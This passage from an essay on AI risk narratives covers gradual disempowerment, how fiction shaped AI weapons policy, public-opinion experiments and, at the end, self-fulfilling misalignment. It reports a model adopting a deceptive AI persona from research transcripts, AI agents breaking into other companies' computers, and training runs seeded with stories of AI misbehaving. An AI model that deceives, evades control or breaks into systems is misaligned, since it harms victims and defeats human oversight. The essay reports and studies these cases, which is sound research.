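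Oil states offer a partial test, because some depend little on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue for taxing AI use soon, before governments lose the incentive to look after people. But it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia. Norway has remained very democratic despite its oil wealth, probably because its democracy was well established before it found oil. Oil wealth seems to make it easier for rulers to ignore citizens without making it inevitable.

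Culture has also depended on people, because an idea that ruins everyone who believes it eventually dies out. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most ideas. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, the press wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which could then easily imitate it.

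These changes could reinforce one another. If people lose their wages, they will probably ask the state for an income, which makes them more dependent on a state that needs them less. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits on lobbying against limits on it. None of this requires an AI system to seek power, and each step may look sensible to the person taking it. Butler's professor in *Erewhon* made a similar argument about machines that improve one at a time.

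### Owners, voters and resistance

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most detailed case against this argument. Davidson accepts that wages may vanish, but says people would still own the companies and the machines. All income would go to human owners unless AI systems earned wages, which governments could tax. The likely result is extreme inequality among people, with a few owners and officials in charge. Davidson sees little reason for those few to lose control as well if AI systems are honest with them and do what they want. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

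Kulveit replied in a comment on the same post, reproduced in a copy of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that ownership and taxation both depend on the state. This dependence matters more when people have no wages to fall back on, whereas today someone who loses their savings can usually still work. He also doubts that people with formal power will keep actual control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how much they collect or how it is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown, which looks more like a conventional takeover than a gradual one.

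Davidson's objection succeeds against the claim that all of humanity would lose power, at least if alignment is solved. But it gives little reassurance to the majority of people, who own almost nothing. It may make little practical difference to them whether the state that ignores them answers to a machine or to a few hundred shareholders.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument himself. In it, AI companies find that customers prefer systems that flatter them, so the companies stop selling ones that give unwelcome warnings. Governments choose systems that justify whatever helps them compete. People gradually hand over nearly everything to machines that give them a small part of the benefit, and they dismiss anyone who objects as a political enemy. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large change was unlikely.

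Voting is another defence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company for AI agents and considers the objection that this would speed up disempowerment. It answers that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could tax AI and give the money to people who lose their jobs. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario that could undermine this defence, in which robots become legal persons in 2030, produce and consume most goods, and eventually outnumber human voters. But legislators can refuse to give robots the vote. It would be wise to separate property rights for AI, which Salib and Goldstein recommend as a way to avoid war, from political rights.

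Even if people come to depend heavily on machines, they may still be able to change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and never have a realistic way to regain it. Airline passengers, for example, depend completely on the pilot but can still choose another airline. Kulveit and colleagues suggest checking whether such choices are disappearing by tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and whether laws have become too complex for people to follow. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping the process.

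As Davidson notes, the process is slow, so people would have time to react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that they almost certainly would. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. He argues that people respond to what they believe is coming, just as a rumour of failure can start a run on a sound bank. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore cause a serious social conflict before such AI exists. If he is right, a quiet decline is less likely than the theory suggests, and fighting between people is more likely.

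## How has the fear of AI weapons moved between fiction and policy?

In a war between people, each side has a reason to build better weapons before its enemy does. In *Second Variety*, Philip K. Dick (1953) imagined where that could end. The Soviet Union has almost won a nuclear war, and the American governments have fled to the Moon. The troops left behind receive "claws", small robots with spinning blades that hunt anything warm. Automatic factories build the claws underground, and each soldier wears a radiation band that keeps them away. The soldiers hate the claws, but tell each other that the Russians would have invented them if the Americans hadn't.

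The claws repair themselves, and people stay away from the factories, which start to design new models on their own. One model looks like a wounded soldier and another like a small boy with a teddy bear. Soldiers let them into their bunkers out of pity, and the robots kill everyone inside. The new models have lead linings, so the bands no longer protect anyone. Major Hendricks, an American officer, learns this from three survivors near the Russian lines. One of them shoots another on suspicion of being a robot, but the dead man was human and the killer is a robot. The third, Tasso, gets Hendricks to hand over his escape rocket and the signal for finding the Moon base. Then he sees several identical Tassos walking towards him. His one consolation is that Tasso's bomb was made to destroy the other models, so the machines are already preparing to fight each other.

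The claws in Dick's story never rebel. One survivor says, "They're doing what they were designed to do." Their makers lose control because they relied on a single safeguard and let the factories change the designs without inspection. The story therefore combines the fear of weapons that escape control with the fear of weapons that do their job too well.

### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

Thirty years later, a film about an automated weapons system did reach a president. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs the events from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, opened on 3 June 1983. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, he described the plot at length to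 his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". After fifteen months of memos and studies, Reagan signed a directive on computer security on 17 September 1984.

The film's warning had come from an expert. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, wrote that skilled people could break into a computer network and move around inside it. His warnings had little effect. When the screenwriters Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes asked him whether their plot was plausible, he told them that some officers left a line open to work from home at weekends. Lasker says in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he arranged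 the Camp David screening through Nancy Reagan, a friend of his parents.

There is strong evidence that *WarGames* prompted Reagan's question, but less evidence that it shaped the policy that followed. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) cites foreign powers, terrorists and criminals, continues programmes begun under an earlier directive and does not mention the film. Donald Latham, its main author, had worked at the National Security Agency. He knew the agency was breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications and expected those countries to do the same to America. The government might well have written a similar policy without the film, though probably later.

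Congress then undid part of the policy. The directive had put the NSA, a military spy agency, in charge of protecting many computers outside the armed forces. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* describes how legislators limited the agency to technical assistance for civilian systems. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that congressional committees also watched clips from *WarGames* while considering the first federal laws against hacking.

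*WarGames* also warned against removing people from decisions about nuclear weapons. General James Hartinger, who ran the command centre that the film depicts, told the writers that he loved this message. But Reagan's directive contains nothing about keeping people in these decisions. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who helped to inspire the teenage hero, claims that both superpowers brought more people back into them after the film, but offers no evidence. Mark Weinberg, an aide who watched it with Reagan, denies that films changed the president's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. The film seems to have influenced policy on hacking, but not on automated war.

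### Biden and the Entity

The evidence is much weaker for the claim that a *Mission: Impossible* film led to President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that Biden had watched *Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The film's villain, a rogue AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

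Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order, a stronger claim than Reed's. The dates make it unlikely that the film started the process. The film came out on 11 July, according to the Michigan radio station WFMK (2023). On 21 July, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that officials were already developing an executive order. Biden had met the heads of AI companies in May and outside experts in June.

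Boak and O'Brien give a more ordinary explanation for one of the order's priorities, labelling AI-generated content. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The order did mention models that might evade human control through deception, like the Entity, but researchers had warned about such systems for years. At most, the film strengthened a concern Biden already had. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

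### "Killer robots" and *Slaughterbots*

Campaigners have used fiction more deliberately. In 2013 Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young explain in Good Authority that campaigners use the name to draw public attention to a complex issue. Diplomats prefer the more technical term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". But the campaign's name also lets supporters of such weapons accuse it of scaremongering, and newspapers often illustrate the subject with a picture of a Terminator.

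Stuart Russell helped to make *Slaughterbots*, a film that the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017 and campaigners showed at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. In the film, a cheerful executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. He tells his audience that $25 million will buy enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use such drones to murder politicians from one party and students who have shared a political video. Russell appears at the end to say that the film combines and miniaturises technologies that already exist.

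The drones in *Slaughterbots* kill exactly the people their owners choose and have no ambitions of their own. Russell worries mainly about scale, because a few people could launch a million drones, while an army needs a million soldiers to fire a million rifles. If nobody can trace the drones, the attackers may also escape punishment.

Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, criticised the film in *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that someone could build such a drone, but thought people would develop defences, even simple ones such as nets. He also doubted that governments would let terrorists obtain the drones in large numbers, or that a treaty would stop terrorists from making their own. Russell and three colleagues replied that a treaty would mainly work by preventing companies from mass-producing the drones. Evidence from the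 war in Ukraine has since partly supported both sides. Small drones cause a large share of the casualties and soldiers hang nets over roads to stop them, though people still fly most of those drones.

David Kirby, who studies how scientists advise film-makers, calls using a frightening film to win support for a cause "the WarGames effect". Ware had only answered two writers' questions, whereas Russell helped make *Slaughterbots* to change policy.

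### The "Terminator conundrum"

Military officials also borrow from films. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", which Kellman and Bahr explain as the problem of machines that can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. Selva compared such a machine to a Terminator with "no conscience". In 2017 he told senators that the military should keep its ethical rules so that it would not unleash robots it did not know how to control.

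Selva's phrase combines two fears that need different remedies. If a weapon might turn on its owner, the owner has good reason to test it, fit a reliable off switch or not use it at all. Rival armies could share safety research, since none of them wants to be attacked by its own weapons. But if a weapon obeys perfectly, the danger is to other people, and better engineering can make that danger worse. Protecting them requires limits on what the weapon may attack and someone who is held responsible for the deaths it causes.

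An obedient weapon can also make it unclear who is responsible for harm. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks and it hits a school bus. The commander did not choose the bus, the programmer did not foresee it, and nobody can put a drone on trial. A state can solve this by making the commander responsible for every launch, but it has to decide to do so.

| Weapon | Who chooses the targets? | Does it escape its owner's control? |
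|---|---|---|
| Skynet | The machine | Yes |
| Dick's claws | The machines | Yes, after the factories redesign them |
| *Slaughterbots* drones | Software, using the owner's criteria | No |
| Gospel and Lavender | Officers, using software's suggestions | No |
| Ukrainian drones with automatic final guidance | Usually a pilot | No |

### Lists of targets and cheap drones

The Israeli computer system Gospel searches large amounts of intelligence and suggests targets. Another Israeli system, Lavender, scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, according to an intelligence officer who spoke to the Associated Press. Neither system fires weapons. The Israeli military says analysts independently examine the suggested targets with senior officers and weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians.

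The Israeli magazine +972 gave a very different account in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. It reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew that about 10 per cent of the system's judgements were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. If those figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and one officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. The military disputes this account, but if it is even roughly accurate, requiring a person to approve each attack offers little protection unless that person has the time and information to refuse.

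Kellman and Bahr quote a Reddit user who wrote that Skynet had arrived under the pleasant name of Lavender. The comparison captures people's horror at a machine that lists whom to kill, but it shifts the blame to the machine. Skynet chose to attack, whereas Israeli officers decided how far to trust Lavender and how many civilian deaths to accept.

In Ukraine the pressure towards autonomy comes from radio jamming. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by video, and loses the drone when the enemy jams the signal. With some newer drones, the pilot selects a target and the drone flies the last stretch by itself. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If a drone costs $500, raising the hit rate from 15 to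 75 per cent cuts the cost per hit from about $3,300 to about $670. Both armies therefore have a strong reason to automate a little more, much like the soldiers in "Second Variety".

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who may set limits on such uses. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the American military, but its terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses. Its officials said they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but a private company should not be able to veto lawful military operations.

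Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in February. He objected that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which would therefore endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not predict that Claude would rebel, and even said that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

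Both sides had a reasonable point. An elected government should normally decide how its army fights, and a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for law. But American law left much of the question open. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and officials can rewrite a directive more easily than Congress can change a law. The reckless break-ins by AI agents later in 2026 strengthened Amodei's argument about reliability.

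### Does the Terminator get in the way?

Critics of the film image argue that it makes people worry about the wrong machines. Good Authority describes an essay by Ed Finn, a scholar of science fiction, who fears that stories about rogue machines distort decisions about how real systems should operate. Russell, who supports a treaty, also objects to the image. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, he said that he had tried and failed to stop journalists from putting a Terminator on every article about autonomous weapons. He thinks the picture makes the weapons look like science fiction and gives the impression that the problem is a conscious machine that hates people.

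Governments can use that confusion. British military doctrine once defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any weapon could meet that standard, so Britain could promise not to build autonomous weapons without giving up anything it was likely to want. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of other countries. Nobody has shown that films caused Britain to define autonomy this way, but a public that expects a Terminator is less likely to notice how many weapons the definition leaves out.

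Campaigners can reply that their proposals do not depend on the Terminator. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) uses "killer robots" as a colloquial term for autonomous weapons. It raises legal and ethical concerns, including accountability and security, none of which requires a machine to rebel. Carpenter and Young tested the charge of scaremongering in a survey experiment and found that the term "killer robots" did not make Americans in general more hostile to the weapons.

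The campaigners have the stronger argument when it comes to the weapons their own proposals cover. The name is crude but accurate for a machine that kills without a further human decision. It is less helpful for Lavender, where a person makes the final decision and may make it badly. A treaty that covers only weapons without human control could exclude such systems.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Their most recent task was to agree on "elements of an instrument", meaning material for a possible treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots says the convention's members have long struggled to agree on bold action against humanitarian harm.

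Support for a treaty has nevertheless grown. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states called in September 2025 for negotiations based on the group's draft text, and that 156 backed a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). They included 66 of the convention's 128 members, a slim majority that would win a vote but is far short of consensus.

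The expert talks ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the foreign minister of the Netherlands, which chaired the talks, announced that all 128 states had agreed on a text. Campaigners accused leading countries of stalling, and Human Rights Watch said the final report was "significantly watered down". The text is not binding and left the question of treaty negotiations to the convention's Review Conference, which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* lists for 16 to 20 November 2026. Even if the conference decided to negotiate, a treaty would still have to be worked out, and states that refused to join would remain free to build the weapons.

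## Do these stories change what people think about AI?

Stuart Russell helped make *Slaughterbots* because he expected a film to change minds. Most people have seen films about dangerous machines. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey of eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Seeing these films did not necessarily make anyone afraid.

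The best way to find out is to randomly assign people to watch a film or not, because the two groups should then differ only in what they watched. Researchers have run few experiments like this. More often they survey people about what they watch and what they think of AI, which can show that the two are correlated but not that one causes the other.

### Experiments with labels, pictures and a film

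Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young found that the label "killer robots" did not make Americans in general more hostile to autonomous weapons. They also tested whether reminding people of films would. They gave 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. If films drive the fear, those asked about films first should have opposed the weapons more. In their summary for Good Authority, they report that the reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole.

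Heavy viewers of science fiction were an exception. They opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Only the reminder was randomly assigned, so these viewers may have differed from other people in ways besides how much science fiction they watched. They were also a small part of the sample. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

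Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the effects of words and pictures together on 1,936 American adults. Some people read that AI could "solve many of the world's problems", some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both statements or neither. They were also randomly assigned to see pictures of household assistants such as Alexa, friendly robots or two film villains (Skynet, with one of its Terminators, and Ultron from the *Avengers* series), or no picture. They then rated their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

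Average support was 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful statement and 2.41 among those who read only the fearful one. The difference is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the hopeful statement would be more favourable about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no statement, whose average was 2.50. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves.

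Some combinations seemed to have a larger effect, with support lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the fearful statement and highest (2.70) among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful one. But these are the extremes of 16 groups of about 120 people each, and such groups would typically differ by up to 0.3 through chance alone. The experiment also lasted only minutes, so it is weak evidence about the effect of watching such films since childhood.

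A whole film is a better test. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends his care robot. The other film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about a man who says he can time travel, and has no robots. The students who watched *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later.

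They were hardly more willing to use such a robot, though. The difference was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which a clearer idea of robots makes people think robots would fit into their lives, which in turn makes them more willing to use one. The film did give viewers a clearer idea of robots, but the later steps are only correlations. The robot in *Robot & Frank* is friendly, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about dangerous technology might have the opposite effect.

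*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction in general. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. If stories about AI work similarly, they may have more effect on which responses to a threat people would accept than on how likely people think the threat is, though nobody seems to have tested this.

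### Why science fiction fans can look friendlier

In some surveys, people who have seen more robot films like robots more. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. The more films people had seen, the less negative their attitudes to robots (a correlation of −0.28, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes). Three films with friendly robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, were each linked to slightly warmer attitudes. None of the films with hostile robots, including *The Terminator*, was linked to colder attitudes.

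Nearly half of these viewers were at a London event where people dress up and explore a film set before a screening, in this case of *Blade Runner*, so they were not typical. People who like technology are probably more likely to watch films about it, which could produce the correlation even if the films make them more afraid. Suppose 100 enthusiasts rate AI at 7 out of 10 and 100 other people rate it at 4. If 80 of the enthusiasts and 20 of the others watch robot films, the viewers average 6.4 and the non-viewers 4.6. If the films then frighten every viewer enough to lower their rating by half a point, the viewers average 5.9 and still look friendlier to AI than the non-viewers.

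Riek and colleagues acknowledge that science fiction fans may already have been interested in technology. Carpenter and Young's finding about heavy viewers has a similar problem, since people who already distrusted military technology may have chosen to watch films about it.

Interviewing the same people twice makes this less of a problem. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) questioned 1,205 of the 1,936 Americans again about six months after the picture experiment. People who watched more science fiction were neither more nor less supportive of AI overall than other people, and their support changed no differently over time.

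Support for AI differed among some groups of fans. Among people who closely followed technology news, regular viewers of science fiction had a predicted support score of 2.89 in the second survey, compared with 2.30 for non-viewers. But among regular viewers, those who often talked about technology scored only 1.77, compared with 2.65 for those who seldom did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly positive news reassured some fans, while frightening films gave others more to talk about. This is plausible, but the combinations of viewing with news use or conversation explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's later attitudes.

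### What people can imagine and what they expect

A film could also limit the futures people can picture without changing what they think will happen. In their Budapest interviews, Vicsek and Pinter distinguished between what people could picture and what they expected, so a student could describe a robot war scene by scene and still be confident that it would never happen.

In interviews, 60 students aged 19 to 23 had to imagine a very good future and a very bad one. Thirty were interviewed in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 in 2024 and 2025.

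Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The students easily described bad futures. One described everything in flames and a civil war against robots, then said this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. Another answered, "Like the Matrix!" A reference like that makes sense only if the listener knows the story too, as with "Skynet Day" in July 2026.

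The good futures were much less detailed. Students hoped for better health care, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes, but imagined the rest of society much as it is now. Few could think of a hopeful film. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and blame a shortage of attractive stories about the future. They worry that people who cannot picture a good future will find it hard to debate or work towards one. They suggest asking groups to agree on a desirable future and then work backwards to the steps that would lead to it.

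Only two students called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most were in between and typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few disliked the gloom so much that they became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, in which case the uprising story could make them less worried than they should be.

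The interviews are good evidence that the gap exists among these students, but weaker evidence that films caused it. There was no comparison group that had grown up without such films, and disasters may be easier to describe than contentment. One student said that a future in which everyone is happy offers less drama. Young, educated city-dwellers may also be less afraid of AI than older people, and they have probably seen more dystopias. The second group relied less on films and more on their own use of tools such as ChatGPT, and they talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. Since these were different students, some of that change may be due to who took part.

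### Eight stories in a British survey

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal report a larger survey about the four hopes and four fears in Cave and Dihal's scheme. The sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom was weighted to represent the population. Those who had heard of AI read a one-sentence version of each hope and fear, then said whether they had come across it in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and whether they thought it would come true.

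| Hope or fear | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

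Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Even the hope that AI would strengthen the country's military caused more concern than excitement. People's concern about an outcome also did not closely match how likely they thought it was. Alienation worried as many people as obsolescence, but only about half as many thought alienation was likely.

Nearly a third of people thought it likely that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", and only 16 per cent thought it unlikely. The sentence they read did not mention a revolt or an attack, so thinking it likely is very different from expecting an uprising.

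Before they saw these sentences, 622 people described AI in their own words. A quarter of them mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction, and just two of those named *The Terminator*. When Brewer and colleagues asked Americans for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 named *The Terminator* or Skynet. The Budapest students mentioned films far more often, probably because Vicsek and Pinter asked them to imagine the worst. Most people know the story and can use it when a question prompts them to, but they don't usually think of it when they hear "AI".

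The belief that one cannot influence AI may matter more for politics. In the British survey, 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some blamed companies or governments, and others said that technology would advance whatever anyone did. People who believe this have little reason to take part in decisions about AI, even if they never expect a machine to attack them.

### Hopeful newspapers and a worried public

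People also learn about AI from the news, which for decades was more cheerful than the films. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, paid online workers to rate more than 8,000 paragraphs from thirty years of the *New York Times*. From 1986 to 2016, optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled, but it started low, and there were only 231 mentions in total. Some of those may be mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of three workers thought it expressed that fear.

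Fast and Horvitz used the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion, which now looks doubtful. Brewer and colleagues found that 55 per cent of a sample of American news stories from 2020 presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger. In the public's own descriptions of AI, 13 per cent mentioned dangers and 9 per cent mentioned progress. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention either one, and they became slightly more supportive of AI over the next six months.

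Later studies of the press disagree about its tone. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an emphasis on economics. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American newspapers were cautious and wrote more about current uses than distant futures. Articles were more positive when only the people who made or sold an AI tool discussed it. According to Corvinus University, these articles came from the year before generative AI took off, so the caution was not a reaction to ChatGPT. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) also identifies a "cautionary bias" in North American news.

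*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, however, classified 18.3 per cent of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 as positive and only 5.1 per cent as negative. The method may explain part of the disagreement. Sentiment software usually measures the tone of words, which Fast and Horvitz warn is not the same as optimism about AI. The software might rate a headline saying that AI had outperformed doctors as positive, even if a doctor would find it alarming.

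The pictures can also be more frightening than the text. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between 2020 and 2023 often treated the advance of AI as inevitable but left open where it would lead. Such coverage could leave readers feeling that they have no say, as many people in the British survey did, even if they don't believe that machines will rebel.

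### How much of the fear comes from stories?

Current polls find widespread fear of AI, but much of it is about work. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which people were particularly worried about entry-level jobs and young people's prospects. One in five expected AI to lead to civil unrest, and two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. In a Tony Blair Institute poll, *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 39 per cent of British adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent saw it as an opportunity.

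Other polls cover fears closer to those in the films. In 2016, well before ChatGPT, 36 per cent of Britons told the British Science Association that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). In a Polish survey described in SWPS University's *From The Matrix to Westworld*, 47 per cent worried that AI could become independent of humans and 48 per cent that it could take human form. The second worry probably comes partly from films, since most AI that people use has no body.

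The studies so far suggest that stories explain very little of the difference in how much people fear AI. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, the written statements accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in support for AI, and the pictures for less. Riek and colleagues found a stronger link, but in their survey people who had seen more films were less hostile to robots. Broader attitudes seem to matter more. In *Conditional Values* (2026), which compares many countries, the best predictor of a favourable view of AI was a general belief that science and technology do good.

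However, these figures describe differences between people, and a story that nearly everyone knows could make a whole population more afraid without creating such differences. Measuring that effect would require a similar population that had never heard the story, which would be hard to find. The stories could therefore matter more than the experiments suggest, especially for the fear of losing control. They are a less likely source of the fear about jobs, which people can get from their workplace or the news. But even someone who reports a fear of losing control in 2026 may be thinking of the AI agents that actually broke into other companies' computers that summer, rather than of Skynet.

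## Do stories about hostile AI make AI systems behave worse?

Companies train language models on large amounts of human writing, including stories about hostile machines and commentary on those stories. Some researchers worry that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems that lie, resist shutdown or attack people will learn to act the same way. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (Turner, 2025) calls this self-fulfilling misalignment, because warnings about AI would help cause the behavior they describe. If the effect is strong, stories about AI uprisings could do harm even if no human believed them.

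Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind calls the effect "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

### How a model could learn the part

In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right answer more likely. The next word often depends on who is speaking, so the model learns how doctors, pirates and computers in films usually talk. At this stage, the model will continue whatever text it is given, whether a horror story or a recipe.

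Later training turns this general mimic into an assistant. The company shows the model examples of good answers and rewards the model's better attempts. But nobody can write an example for every situation. In situations the examples don't cover, the model may behave as its pretraining text suggests an AI would.

Models can apply descriptions of AI systems to themselves. Transformer mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model on sentences saying that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. One of the clearest real cases happened by accident at Anthropic, and involved safety research rather than fiction. During training, a Claude 4 model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from research transcripts that Anthropic had published, and the company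 had to train the model further to remove it.

### Four models with different reading

A controlled test requires models that differ only in what their training text says about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four such models from scratch, for roughly $35,000 each. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents described AI systems misbehaving for one model, and behaving well under pressure for the other.

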